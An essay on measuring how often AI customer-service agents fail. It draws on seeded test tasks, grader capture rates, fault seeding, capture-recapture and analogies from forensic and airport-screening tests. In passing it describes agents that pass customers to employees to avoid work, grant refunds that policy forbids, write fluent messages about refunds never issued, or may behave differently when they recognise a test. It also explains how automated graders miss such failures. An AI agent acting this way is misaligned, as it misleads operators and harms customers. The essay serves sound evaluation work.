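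Plainer errors are common too. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, checked the 50 airline tasks in the original tau-bench and found faults in 25. The answer key contradicted the policy in nine tasks, the instructions were ambiguous in eight, and the database or the grading had errors in eight. The researchers then measured how often 13 models would get a task right five times out of five. The average was 20.8% on all the tasks and 40.0% on the sound ones. Part of that rise comes from the method, since the researchers began their search with tasks that almost every agent failed. An earlier audit by Amazon reached the same verdict on 41 of the 50 tasks, so even careful reviewers disagree about which tasks are faulty.

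Errors in the answer key matter most when the agent rarely fails. Let f be the agent's true failure rate and e the share of answer keys that mark correct work as wrong. The measured failure rate is f + e(1 − f). If 3% of keys do this, an agent that truly fails 20% of tasks has a measured failure rate of 22.4%, which is close enough for most purposes. An agent that truly fails 2% has a measured rate of 4.9%, and more than half of its apparent failures come from wrong keys.

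Anthropic considers a task good if two experts would independently reach the same verdict on it. It also recommends working out a reference solution to prove that the task can be passed. After the test, the retailer's tester can read all 20 failed trajectories in an afternoon. The tester should also read a random sample of passes, because rechecking failures alone can only lower the failure rate. Publishing the failure count before and after corrections shows readers how much the tester changed after seeing the results.

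### When the agent gives no answer

An AI agent that hands a customer to an employee may be making the right decision or avoiding work. Forensic laboratories face the same problem when an examiner reports that the evidence is inconclusive.

*Blind testing in firearms* (Neuman, Hundl and colleagues, 2022) describes tests at the Houston Forensic Science Center, where staff outside the firearms section slip mock cases into the ordinary workload. The examiners compare two bullets or two cartridge cases under a microscope and decide whether the same gun fired both. They can report an identification (the same gun), an elimination (different guns) or an inconclusive result. A second examiner checks every comparison.

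Between December 2015 and June 2021, the examiners reported 570 conclusions in 51 mock cases. For 12 of these, the laboratory no longer knew the right answer because somebody had forgotten to mark the bullets with invisible ink or the ink had rubbed off. In another 29, the examiners correctly judged that fragments and other items were unfit for comparison. The remaining 529 were comparisons with a known answer, 386 of items from the same gun and 143 of items from different guns.

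The examiners made no wrong identifications or eliminations, but they called 225 comparisons inconclusive, including 31% of those from the same gun and 74% of those from different guns. The laboratory reports an overall inconclusive rate of 40.3%, which includes the 29 unfit items in the total. The rate is 42.5% among the 529 comparisons with a definite correct answer. Bullets were much harder to judge than cartridge cases (62% inconclusive against 22%), partly because fewer parts of a gun touch the bullet.

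The laboratory counted all 225 as satisfactory. Professional standards allow an inconclusive result when the marks are too poor, and the laboratory had deliberately included difficult items, such as bullets from guns that leave faint marks. Forcing the examiners to choose would probably have produced errors. But someone still had to judge whether the marks were too poor. The laboratory had not consistently recorded beforehand which comparisons it expected to be inconclusive, and the section's management reviewed the results afterwards. So for two comparisons in five, knowing whether the items came from the same gun was not enough to tell whether the examiners had done well. Inconclusive results can also fail to clear a suspect whose gun was not the one used. When the items came from different guns, the examiners said so in only 37 of 143 comparisons.

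The laboratory chose hard cases, so these figures don't show how often its ordinary work is inconclusive. None of the 51 cases had a wrong answer, but that is compatible with errors in up to about 6% of such cases. It is safest to count cases rather than comparisons, because comparisons within a case share the same guns and examiners.

A retailer has to make the same choice about handovers. Suppose the agent receives 300 seeded refunds. It gets 258 right and 12 wrong, and passes the other 30 to an employee. The policy required a handover in eight of those 30.

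| How the tester scores an inconclusive result or a handover | Houston comparisons | Seeded refunds |
|---|---|---|
| Always acceptable | 0 of 529 (0%) | 12 of 300 (4%) |
| Left out of the count | 0 of 304 (0%) | 12 of 270 (4.4%) |
| Always a failure | 225 of 529 (42.5%) | 42 of 300 (14%) |
| Acceptable only where the key calls for it | Unknown | 34 of 300 (11.3%) |

A tester who accepts every handover will record a failure rate of zero for an agent that passes every customer to an employee, while counting every handover as a failure gives the operator a reason to build an agent that guesses. The rule in the last row is the sensible one, but it requires the tester to decide in advance which cases belong with an employee. Publishing wrong outcomes and needless handovers separately also helps, since a refund to the wrong person does more damage than a short wait.

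*Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi, 2026) uses three verdicts: correct, wrong and unknown. Its agents had to count records in a catalogue whose search tool sometimes ignored part of the query and returned a plausible but wrong number. Even when the agents were warned that the number had failed a check, 70.1% of their answers were wrong. Explicitly allowing them to answer "cannot be determined" reduced this to 18.2%, with a range of 0% to 59% across seven models.

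The researchers also built a safeguard that withholds suspect numbers from the agent. When a quarter of the tasks had faults, the agent with this safeguard answered 67% of all tasks, and 3.3% of those answers were wrong. Its failure rate is therefore about 2% if declining to answer is acceptable and about 35% if it is not.

### Whether the agent could have known

A key is unfair if the agent had no way to reach the right outcome. If the kettle's delivery date is only in the courier's system, which the agent can't consult, a wrong decision about the 30-day limit isn't evidence about the agent's competence. A key is also unfair if it depends on information that arrived after the decision, such as a photograph received after the refund had gone through.

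*SSCBench* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) looks at when agents see contradicting evidence in tests that deliberately feed them false information. In one test, the airline's booking tool reported that it had changed a reservation when it had not. The agent could discover this by reading the reservation again. In 101 of 141 runs it relied on the false report, for example by telling the customer that the flight had changed. In 57 of those 101 runs it never saw the contradicting record, and in 27 it saw the record only after it had first used the report. It had seen the record beforehand in the other 17, so only those runs show an agent ignoring the evidence.

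The agents differed greatly in how often they checked the reservation. GPT-5.6 Luna saw that it was unchanged in time in all 29 of its runs, while DeepSeek V4 Pro did not see this in any of its 30. In a paired test, when the researchers removed a cue to reread the reservation from the tool's wording, reliance on the false report rose from 76 of 115 runs to all 115.

When measuring a failure rate, the tester can count a mistake as a failure if the agent could have found the evidence in time with its own tools. An agent that doesn't look for the evidence fails the customer as much as one that misreads it. To say that the agent disregarded the evidence, the tester must find that evidence in the trajectory before the mistake. According to He and colleagues, the evidence must also concern the same record, come from a source at least as authoritative as the false report, and be sufficient given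 the information the agent has, without relying on facts known only to the tester.

### The pull towards checkable tasks

A tester can write down beforehand what a company's records should show after a task, and so catch wrong amounts, missing refunds, changes to the wrong account and confirmation emails that were never sent. Poor judgement, an unpleasant tone and weak research mostly can't be tested this way. Anthropic notes that experts may disagree about whether a research report is comprehensive, and that the right answer shifts as the sources change. A tester can write an answer key for a question about a company's revenue in a particular quarter, but not for a report on whether to buy the company. Even when there is an answer key, it may cover only part of what people want. Kirgis and colleagues cite a finding that software maintainers would not accept about half of the solutions that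 passed a well-known programming test.

Testers can check for some failures of judgement by choosing cases where the right outcome is known. If a customer pleads for a refund that the policy forbids, for example, the agent should refuse, and the tester can check that no refund was issued. On 13 airline tasks with persistent customers, Kirgis and colleagues found that GPT-4 Turbo was about four times as likely as Gemini 2.5 Flash to give in, although the two models had similar overall scores.

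Testers still have good practical reasons to drop awkward cases. *ReIn* (2026), a study of how agents recover from errors in conversation, sought a clean set of tasks from tau-bench, so it removed tasks that changed nothing in the database, depended on the content of the reply or required a handover to a person. These exclusions made sense for the study, but a retailer that filtered its seeds the same way would no longer be testing whether its agent gives correct information or hands over to an employee when it should.

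The resulting error can be large. Suppose that 80% of the retailer's real tasks can have a key, and the agent fails 4% of those and 15% of the rest. The true failure rate is 6.2%, but seeding will show 4% however many seeds the operator sends. The gap may widen if engineers work to lower the measured rate. An operator that publishes the 4% should therefore also publish the 80%, and have people read a sample of the other tasks.

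## Fault seeding and the failures nobody planted

The retailer's 50,000 weekly real tasks have no answer keys. The operator can have an automatic grader check them all and flag those that seem to have gone wrong, but the grader will miss some failures, and the operator can't tell how many from the number of flags. Harlan Mills of IBM worked on the same problem in computer programs, where a tester who has found forty bugs can't tell from that count how many remain.

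Mills proposed a solution in a 1972 IBM report. As *Software Quality* describes it, one member of the test team plants a known number of errors in the program, and the others, who don't know which errors were planted, then find as many errors as they can. The share of planted errors they find shows how thorough the search was, and so roughly how many of the original errors they missed.

### Mills's estimate

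Say the colleague plants S errors, and the testers find s of them along with n errors that nobody planted. Let N be the unknown number of unplanted errors that the program had at the start. The testers have found a share s/S of the planted errors and n/N of the others. If the two shares are equal, then

N ≈ n × S / s.

The estimate can be very sensitive to a single find. *Seeding/Tagging Estimation of Software Errors*, a 1977 report for the US Air Force, uses an example that amounts to a program with 80 errors of its own and 20 planted ones, in which the tester finds 25 errors. If 5 of the 25 are planted, the estimate is 20 × 20 / 5 = 80, which is correct. With 6 planted errors among the 25, the estimate falls to 63, and with 4 it rises to 105.

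The formula also rests on three premises. Planted and unplanted errors must be equally easy to find. Finding one error must not make another easier or harder to find, as it would if a tester recognised a colleague's style in one planted error and looked for more. And everything counted in n must be a real error. The Air Force report assumes that the process basically works, though it calls this a "rash assumption".

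### From planted bugs to missed refunds

The retailer's agent failed 20 of its 500 seeded tasks (S). If the grader flagged 8 of those 20 (s), its capture rate is 40%. If it also flagged 300 of the 50,000 real tasks, and all the flags were right, then about 750 real tasks failed (300 × 20 / 8), and the grader missed about 450 of them.

Catching 8 of the 20 failures is compatible with a capture rate from about 22% to 61%, which puts the number of real failures between roughly 490 and 1,370. That range is too narrow if several of the 20 failures came from one problem with gift cards. It also does not account for a systematic difference between seeded and real failures. If real failures are half as likely to be caught, the capture rate on them is 20% and there are 1,500 of them.

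A more direct estimate applies the seeded failure rate of 4% to the real tasks, which gives 2,000 real failures rather than 750. This estimate assumes that real tasks are as hard for the agent as seeded ones. Mills's method allows them to be easier or harder, but assumes that real and seeded failures are equally easy to catch. Sampling error could only just reconcile the two figures, since the seeded failure rate might be as low as 2.6%, which would mean 1,300 real failures. An operator who calculates both therefore has a warning that one of the assumptions may be wrong, although the disagreement doesn't show which.

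An overall capture rate can also hide large differences between kinds of failure. Suppose the 20 seeded failures were 10 wrong refund amounts, of which the grader caught 7, and 10 addresses that the agent never saved, of which the grader caught 1. Of the 300 flags on real tasks, 140 are for wrong amounts and 160 are for unsaved addresses. Estimating each kind separately gives 140 / 0.7 = 200 wrong amounts and 160 / 0.1 = 1,600 unsaved addresses, for a total of 1,800 failures. The pooled estimate of 750 was far too low because the failures that the grader rarely catches were much more common in real work than among the seeds. However, one catch in ten is very weak evidence, and on its own it is consistent with anywhere from about 400 to 9,000 unsaved addresses.

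Such differences occur in practice. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) examines an agent that takes food and drink orders for clients of the researchers' company, using test conversations that people then read in full. In one batch, the readers found nine recurring problems, of which the automatic grader had caught two. In another, the grader flagged none of 100 conversations, while the readers confirmed 23 defects. The researchers report that the grader was better at noticing errors visible in one message, such as a reply in the wrong language, than errors that required comparing several messages, such as an order placed without a clear confirmation.

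Much of the problem was that the check for whether a round passed ignored the grader's notes. The language model that graded the conversations had noted a suspected bug in 125 of 220 rounds, but the check responded only to crashes and a few fixed rules. So the operator has to measure the capture rate of whatever it counts as a flag. A high capture rate for the model's notes doesn't apply to a dashboard that never shows them. If the dashboard shows no flags at all, the estimate 0 × S / s is zero however many failures there are.

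### False alarms

So far every flag has been right. Let f be the true failure rate, c the capture rate and a the false-alarm rate. The grader flags a share c of the failures and a share a of the successes, so the share of all tasks that it flags is

q = cf + a(1 − f).

Solving for f gives

f = (q − a) / (c − a).

This is the Rogan-Gladen formula, published in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978) to correct the number of positive results in medical screening. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies the same correction to language models used as graders, and *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) writes it for a failure rate, as here. When a is zero, the formula reduces to Mills's estimate.

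The grader flagged 0.6% of the retailer's real tasks. If its false-alarm rate is only 0.2%, the failure rate is 0.4% / 39.8%, or about 1%, and the estimated number of failures falls from 750 to about 500. Roughly 100 of the 300 flags are then false. Even a low false-alarm rate produces this many false flags because successes far outnumber failures.

| Capture rate on real failures | No false alarms | False-alarm rate 0.2% | False-alarm rate 0.4% | False-alarm rate 0.6% |
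|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 500 | 330 | 170 | 0 |
| 40% | 750 | 500 | 250 | 0 |
| 20% | 1,500 | 1,010 | 510 | 0 |

The case in the last column is possible. Even if the grader raised no false alarms on the 480 seeded successes, its true false-alarm rate could be about 0.6% (the usual rule of thumb for zero events gives an upper limit of 3 / 480). That rate would produce 300 false flags in 50,000 successful tasks, so the seeded results don't exclude the possibility that all the grader's flags were wrong.

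Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, give a formula that splits the uncertainty in the corrected estimate by source. If the grader had wrongly flagged one of the 480 successes, the corrected estimate would be about 490 failures, with a standard error of about 295. About 77% of the variance would come from uncertainty about the false-alarm rate, 21% from uncertainty about the capture rate, and only 2% from the sample of real tasks, so grading another 50,000 real tasks would barely reduce the standard error.

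In their example, 12 of 225 pregnant women and girls in East Africa (5.3%) tested positive for HIV on a rapid test. A separate study had compared the test with a more reliable one and found one false positive among 32 uninfected people. The correction lowers the estimate to 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points, which is larger than the estimate. Most of that uncertainty comes from the group of 32.

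The retailer would need about 5,000 seeded successes, with no false alarms among them, to show that at most a tenth of its 300 flags are false alarms. At its present rate, that would take more than ten weeks. Having people read the 300 flagged trajectories would be quicker. If they confirm 200 as failures, the estimate is 200 / 0.4 = 500, and the false-alarm rate is no longer needed. Uncertainty in the capture rate then gives a range of about 330 to 910. The readers have no answer key, so their mistakes would affect the estimate, but checking a suspected failure is easier than searching for one.

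Readers who check a grader's reasons as well as its verdicts on real tasks should do so on seeded tasks too. A grader may flag a refund that went to the wrong card but give the agent's tone as the reason. *RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026) asked 12 language models to judge whether short pieces of chip-design code met their specifications. One model, Llama 3.3 70B, called 74% of the faulty pieces buggy, but correctly explained the fault in only 41% of them. Readers who throw out right verdicts with wrong reasons on real tasks but count them as catches on seeded ones will underestimate the number of failures.

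The premise of no false alarms did not hold in the same experiment, where individual models wrongly rejected between 2% and 59% of the correct code. If an agent's failure rate is near 1%, even a grader that wrongly flags only 2% of correct work would raise more false flags than true ones.

The correction is also fragile. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) notes that it becomes unstable when the capture rate is not much higher than the false-alarm rate, because the formula then divides by a number close to zero. Errors in either rate can also produce impossible results. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), part of a correction for one film catalogue rested on three human labels, and three of the four corrected rates were negative. An operator who measures the two rates once and keeps using them also assumes that they will not change. The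 capture rate could fall even if the grader stays the same, for example because a new version of the agent writes more convincing closing messages.

### Are planted faults as easy to find as real ones?

Mills planted errors, whereas in the retailer's case the tester planted only tasks, and the agent produced the 20 failures itself. This makes it more plausible that those failures look real to the grader, although an artificial task may still provoke unusual ones. A tester who creates extra failures by editing successful trajectories relies fully on Mills's first premise, which software researchers have tested for decades.

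Briand, El Emam and colleagues, in *Quantitative Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models to Control Software Inspections*, cite the software-reliability researcher John Musa's argument that seeded defects are much easier to find than natural ones. If he is right, testers will find a larger share of the seeded defects than of the natural ones, and so underestimate how many natural ones remain.

Andrews, Briand and Labiche (2005), in *Is Mutation an Appropriate Tool for Testing Experiments?*, found the opposite for faults that people had written by hand. They ran 5,000 random sets of 100 tests on each of eight programs. One of these, from the European Space Agency, came with 38 real faults. The researchers also generated mutants, which are copies of a program with one small automatic change, such as a deleted statement or a plus sign turned into a minus. On the agency's program, the median set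 of tests caught 75% of the mutants and 76% of the real faults. Figures that close would have made Mills's estimate almost exactly right.

The other seven programs had faults that experienced engineers had planted by hand to be as realistic as possible. The median set of tests caught 91% to 99% of the mutants in these programs, but only 57% to 90% of the hand-planted faults. Nobody knew how easy real faults in these programs would have been to catch, so the comparison between hand-planted and real faults is indirect. One reason the hand-planted faults were harder to catch is that the researchers who first assembled them had thrown out about 38% of the candidates as too easy to detect and 18% as too hard.

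Musa's view and this result are therefore compatible. Crude edits will produce easy faults, and discarding anything the grader spots at once will leave hard ones. In either case, the tester can't tell from the planted faults alone how far they differ from natural ones. The retailer's tester should keep every edited trajectory that meets a rule chosen in advance, including those that look too obvious.

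The encouraging result for mutants came from a single program. A later study by Namin and Kakarla used a different tool on the same program and found only a weak correlation between catching mutants and catching real faults. *Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?* (Just, Jalali and colleagues, 2014) describes that disagreement and examines 357 real faults that developers had fixed in five large Java programs. For 73% of the faults, the test that exposed the real fault also caught at least one mutant that the earlier tests had missed.

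The researchers thought that better rules for making mutants would help with about another 10% of the faults. The remaining 17%, or 63 faults, had no suitable mutant. In 37 of these, the programmer had used the wrong algorithm, which no small change to correct code can imitate. Similarly, if an agent misunderstands the entire returns policy, changing a number in one of its successful trajectories won't reproduce that failure.

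*Re-visiting the coupling between mutants and real faults* (Laurent, Gaffney and Ventresque, 2022) repeated the exercise with newer tools on 337 real faults from 15 projects and found a matching mutant (an artificial fault) for 80.7% of them. But fewer than 4% of the mutants produced by any one mutation rule matched a real fault.

Just and colleagues also found that sets of tests that caught more mutants tended to catch more real faults. This correlation can help an operator choose between two graders, but Mills's estimate also needs the chosen grader to catch edited and natural failures at the same rate. A grader that catches 80% of edited failures and 40% of natural ones may still be the better of the two, but the operator's estimate of the number of natural failures would be half the true number.

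Evidence on language models as reviewers is newer and mostly suggests that planted faults are easier to catch. Mahmud tested 12 models on real bugs, which other language models had made while writing code, and on mutants of the same 42 designs. In 504 verdicts on each kind, the reviewers missed real bugs 28 times and mutants 9 times. Mahmud suggests that a mutant changes one visible detail, while a bug written by a language model sits in code generated to look right. The same could well apply to an agent that never issued a refund and then wrote a fluent message about it.

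This matters more for estimating how many bugs the reviewers missed than for estimating the total. The reviewers found 476 of the 504 real bugs. An operator who assumed they caught real bugs at the same rate as mutants would estimate a total of 485, only 4% too low, but would also estimate that they missed 9 bugs when they actually missed 28.

*Bigger Isn't Always Better* (Kumar, Bararia and Raj, 2026) reports a much larger gap. Its best model scored 0.847 on code changes with injected bugs and 0.066 on real ones, on a scale from 0 to 1 that combines the share of bugs found with the share of findings that were correct. Little of this gap can be confidently attributed to planting, because the real changes had a median length of 117 lines, compared with 5 for the artificial ones, and the researchers derived the locations of the real bugs automatically from whatever the developers had changed.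 The paper also reports that pooling two models' findings lowered the share of bugs found, which shouldn't happen if the scoring is consistent. One of the three researchers works for a company with a code-review product.

A tester can also ask a language model to write the faults. *Beyond Fixed Fault Models* (2026) compares this with rule-based fault injection in OpenStack, a system for running cloud servers. The language model could adapt a fault to the surrounding code in ways the fixed rules didn't cover, but it sometimes changed several things at once or replaced too much of the original. A refund trajectory edited to contain three inconsistencies will be easier to recognize as faulty than one with a single wrong card number, so somebody has to check the model's edits.

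The most useful check for the retailer is to compare how often the grader catches natural and edited failures of the same kind. If it catches 8 of the agent's own 20 failures but 150 of 200 edited ones, the edited failures are too easy, and having more of them shouldn't reassure anybody.

### Two reviewers and no seeds

The number of missed failures can be estimated without planting any errors. Biologists estimate a fish population by catching and marking some fish, releasing them, and counting how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. In software, two people can search the same program separately. The errors the first person finds serve as the marked fish, or as Mills's planted errors. The Air Force report credits this variant to M. Hyman.

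If the first reviewer finds A failures, the second finds B, and M are on both lists, the second reviewer has caught a share M/A of the first one's failures. Dividing B by that share gives the total:

N ≈ A × B / M.

The method is called capture-recapture. Say two reviewers each read the same 5,000 of the retailer's real trajectories. One finds 60 failures, the other finds 50, and 30 are on both lists. The estimated total is 60 × 50 / 30 = 100 failures. Together they found 80 different failures, so both missed about 20. These failures occurred on real tasks, so nobody has to worry about whether an edited refund is realistic.

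But the two reviewers may miss the same failures. If there were another 100 failures in which the agent never saved a new address but the conversation looked perfect, neither reviewer would find them by reading conversations, so the formula would still give 100 when the true number was 200.

Inspections of real documents suggest that this is a serious problem. Briand and colleagues studied records of NASA software professionals searching requirements documents for a known number of defects, such as the 29 in a 17-page specification for a cash machine. No version of capture-recapture was accurate enough with fewer than four inspectors, and the estimates could be far too low. For four or more, the researchers recommended a version that allows some defects to be harder to find than others. Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam, in *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*,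 also found that the method underestimates the remaining faults, and proposed a correction based on past experience. Ahrefors, Thelin and colleagues wrote in *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research* that experience of using the method in practice was still needed.

Running the same grader twice doesn't provide a second, independent reviewer. When Mahmud drew five verdicts from each of three models, 93% to 94% of the items received five identical verdicts. If two runs flag 50 failures each and 47 are the same, the estimated total is 53, which is also the number the runs found between them. The operator would conclude that nothing was missing, even if there were 125 failures and each run caught only 40% of them.

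Different models may share blind spots too. In Kumar and colleagues' test, none of the five models found anything in 19 of the 150 samples.

Reviewers who look for different things, which the Air Force report calls "fishing in different waters", cause the opposite error. They rarely find the same failure, so M is small and the estimate is too high. *PROBE* (2026) compares the bugs that AI coding agents find in software projects with the ones the projects' maintainers fix. The best of ten models found only 20.8% of the maintainers' bugs, yet a panel of language models judged most of the agents' findings to be real bugs. The agents tended to find local mistakes such as wrong arithmetic, while the bugs the maintainers fixed more often involved incomplete handling of input or errors in the parts of a program that other programs use. If the retailer's two reviewers differed like this and had only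 5 failures in common, the estimate would rise from 100 to 600.

Seeded tasks can help test whether two reviewers are independent. If one catches 12 of the 20 seeded failures and the other catches 10, independent reviewers should have about 6 in common. An overlap of 9 or more would happen by chance only about 1% of the time, and would suggest that they find the same failures easy. Seeds can also reveal failures that both reviewers miss, which capture-recapture can't do. For the unsaved addresses, checking the customer database would be more useful than adding a second reader of conversations.

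### Failures that customers report

Operators also learn about failures from complaints, but seeded tasks can't measure what share of failures lead to one. A fictitious customer complains about a missing refund only if the script includes a complaint, so the tester determines the complaint rate by writing the scripts.

A tester can measure what happens after a complaint. If 20 fictitious customers report that their refund never came, and only 13 of the messages reach the team that counts failures, the operator knows that about a third of such complaints get lost. To find out how often real customers complain, the operator has to start from real failures. If reviewers find 50 failures in a random sample of real tasks, and 6 of the affected customers had complained, the complaint rate is 12%, at least for the kinds of failure that reviewers can find.

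## Whether results on seeded tasks hold for real tasks

We can apply the failure rate on seeded tasks to real tasks only if both are equally hard for the agent, and often they are not.

### Weighting by type of task

For each type of task k, let wₖ be its share of the real tasks and fₖ the rate at which the agent fails real tasks of that type. The overall failure rate is

f = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + w₃f₃ + …

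The operator can get the shares from its log, but it can take the failure rates from seeded tasks only if seeded and real tasks of each type are equally hard for the agent. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues, 2026) uses this formula for systems in which several language models vote on an answer, and requires tasks of one type to be exchangeable in difficulty. For the retailer, this means that knowing a dispute was seeded should not help anyone predict how hard it is.

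Suppose the retailer improves its agent and then sends four weeks' worth of seeds, 2,000 in all, split equally over the three types.

| Type of task | Share of real tasks | Failure rate on seeds | Contribution to overall rate | Contribution if real disputes fail at 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refund | 60% | 2% | 1.2 points | 1.2 points |
| Address change | 30% | 1% | 0.3 points | 0.3 points |
| Disputed charge | 10% | 9% | 0.9 points | 3.0 points |
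| All | 100% | 4.0% (unweighted) | 2.4% | 4.5% |

The raw failure rate is 4.0%, which would be right for a shop where a third of all requests were disputes. Weighting by the real shares gives 2.4%. But if real disputes are messier than seeded ones and the agent gets 30% of them wrong, the true rate is 4.5%, almost twice the weighted estimate. The raw figure is closer in this case only because it overstates the share of disputes and understates how often the agent fails on them, and these two errors nearly cancel.

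Splitting the seeds equally is still reasonable. It provides about 667 seeded disputes, which gives their failure rate a standard error of 1.1 percentage points. A proportional split would provide only 200, with a standard error of 2.0 points. The standard error of the overall estimate is only slightly larger with an equal split (0.36 points instead of 0.34).

*A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) points out that benchmarks usually average over tasks or subjects as if users met them all equally often, and proposes publishing scores weighted by actual use. The choice of weights can matter more than the choice of model. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, cites two reading-comprehension tests on which GPT-4o scored 90.9% and 55.2%. GPT-4o would answer about 87% of questions correctly for a user whose work is nine-tenths like the first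 test, and about 59% for a user with the opposite mix.

Zhao also separates testing to find faults from testing to estimate how often those faults will cause failures. A study of nine large IBM products found that about a third of the observed faults each surfaced, on average, once in 5,000 years of use. Removing a hundred such faults prevents 0.02 failures a year, a tenth as many as removing one fault that surfaces every five years. A tester who chooses the hardest cases as seeds may help the engineers a great deal, but can't estimate the failure rate without knowing how common those cases are and weighting them accordingly.

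To weight the task types, the operator has to define them by features visible in the request, or nobody can sort the log into them. Tunctürk and colleagues, whose system read hazard warnings for chemicals, sorted their test cases by the number of warnings in the official record. They note that a real log would need a substitute visible beforehand, such as the size of the molecule. If the retailer wants a separate type for messy disputes, it needs a rule for recognising them before the agent has failed on them.

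The share of each type of request also changes. If disputes rise to 20% of requests after Christmas and refunds fall to 50%, the weighted failure rate rises from 2.4% to 3.1%, even though the agent is as good as before. An outside auditor may not know the shares at all. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) weights a model's results by use, but simulates the mix of use from benchmarks because its researchers had no real usage data. An auditor who doesn't know the shares can report a range. If disputes make up between 5% and 20% of the retailer's requests, and two-thirds of the rest are refunds, the failure rate estimated from the seeds is between 2.0% and 3.1%.

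### Why real tasks may be harder or easier

A seeded task with a short customer history doesn't test whether the agent can find the relevant line in a long one. The fictitious customer has three orders and no other history, while a real customer may have 140 orders, two addresses, and a recent chat in which an employee promised a refund that the policy doesn't allow.

Real requests are also vaguer than seeded ones. The tester knows that the kettle arrived 12 days ago and tends to write this into the request, while a customer may write "still waiting for my money" and expect the shop to know which payment they mean. Even when a request is clear, its wording can affect accuracy. Zhao cites a finding that accuracy on an older model, LLaMA-2-13B, differed by up to 76 percentage points between prompt formats with the same meaning. That is an extreme case, and it doesn't show how often users write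 in the formats that lower accuracy, but it does show that two versions of the same request may not be equally hard.

Seeded tasks can also miss rare combinations of features. Suppose disputes can have any of twenty unusual features, such as a foreign currency or a deceased account holder, and each occurs independently in 2% of disputes. A third of disputes will have at least one, and about 6% will have two or more. There are 190 possible pairs, and a tester who gives each scripted dispute only one unusual feature covers none of them. Testers also tend to write cases from the policy document, so their cases tend to cover the situations its authors anticipated.

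Some differences make seeded tasks harder than real ones. Many real requests are trivial, whereas testers tend to choose borderline cases, such as a return requested on day 31 when the limit is 30 days. If testers send more of these than customers do, the seeded tasks will overstate the failure rate. An agent that recognises a test may also behave differently, which could raise or lower the measured rate.

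*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest measurement for customer-service agents. It tested the same agent on 165 airline and retail tasks from tau-bench, with 451 people playing the customer instead of the usual language model. The people and the models had the same instructions. The agent failed in 36.4% of conversations with people. It failed less often with most general-purpose models, and in 22.2% of conversations with the easiest of them.

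The way simulated customers wrote may explain this. When GPT-4o played the customer, 1% of its messages were short, compared with 29% of people's, and 49% were polite, compared with 15%. Simulated customers tended to give their name, email address and order number at once, while a person might ask for help with a return "under Sarah". When the agent made a mistake, simulated customers politely changed course, while people complained. The agent did worse with four models trained to imitate users than it did with people, but the researchers attributed this to the models' trouble following the instructions. Prompting a model to behave more like a person made some of its habits more realistic but made the overall match worse.

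The participants were paid to play a role, so the gap between simulated and actual customers could be even larger. A person with a real $400 dispute has more reason to be angry and less idea of what information the agent needs.

Simulated customers can also make an agent look worse than it is on some tasks and better on others. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) chose 18 retail tasks that a GPT-4o agent had attempted five times each with simulated customers. It had succeeded in none of the five runs on three of the tasks, in one run on another three, and so on up to all five, so its average success rate was 50%. With people in the United States the average was fairly close, at 45.2%. But on the tasks where the agent had never succeeded with simulated customers, it succeeded with people 30.8% of the time, and on those where it had succeeded 60% of the time,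 it succeeded with people only 39.0% of the time. Selection probably explains part of the first difference, since an agent with a true success rate of 20% on a task will fail five times in a row about a third of the time, but it doesn't explain the second.

The agent also succeeded less often with speakers of African American Vernacular English (39.4% of conversations) than with speakers of Standard American English (50.6%). Seeds written in one dialect can therefore give a failure rate that is accurate for one group of customers but not for another, and a single rate for all disputes will not show the difference.

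### Threat projection at airports

Airport security has tested this kind of inference on a much larger scale. Many airports use threat image projection, in which the X-ray machine adds a stored picture of a bomb, gun or knife to the images of between 1% and 4% of passengers' bags. When screeners see something suspicious, they press a button and learn at once whether the threat was projected. The machine records hits and misses, and EU rules require extra training for screeners who score too low.

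Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed 1,199,838 such projections, shown to 728 screeners at one European airport between July 2015 and June 2019. They first asked how many projections it takes to tell good screeners from bad ones. For each half-year, they randomly split each screener's projections in half and compared the scores on the two halves, repeating this 10,000 times. This measured the score's reliability, which is the share of its variation that comes from lasting differences between screeners.

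Reliability rose with the number of projections, just as the formula for averaging mystery-shopping scores predicts. To reach a reliability of 0.7, which is usually enough for comparing groups, a screener needed 93 projections in the first half-year and 189 in the last. A reliability of 0.9, which is advisable when someone's job depends on the score, required 357 projections in the first half-year and 728 in the last, when no screener saw that many.

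The later scores were less useful because of a ceiling effect. As the average hit rate approached and passed 90%, screeners' scores bunched near the top and no longer distinguished them well. The data don't show whether the hit rate rose because screeners became better at finding threats or because they became familiar with the pictures, of which the airport replaced at least 10% a year.

The researchers then compared these scores with the results of 1,184 covert tests, in which people posing as passengers tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. For each test, they used the screener's hit rate on projected threats in the six months before and the six months after. Screeners with better projection scores also did better in the covert tests. A score one standard deviation higher was associated with about 46% higher odds of finding the item, after controlling for factors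 such as the type of item and the difficulty of the test. For a screener who would otherwise find the average 79% of items, that means finding roughly 85%.

Screeners' scores on projected threats predicted which of them would find more real objects in real bags, but overstated how many they would find. Screeners found 79% of the items in the covert tests and a higher share of the projected threats. Buser and colleagues warn that a screener who finds 90% of projected threats should not be expected to find 90% of actual threats.

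Even the 79% isn't the rate for actual smugglers, because the airport's quality-control team chose what to hide and where. The odds of finding an item were about an eighth as high in the hardest category of test as in the easiest, so a different mix of tests would have given a different average. The study compares one kind of planted case with a more realistic kind, which is probably the best anyone can do when real bombs are so rare.

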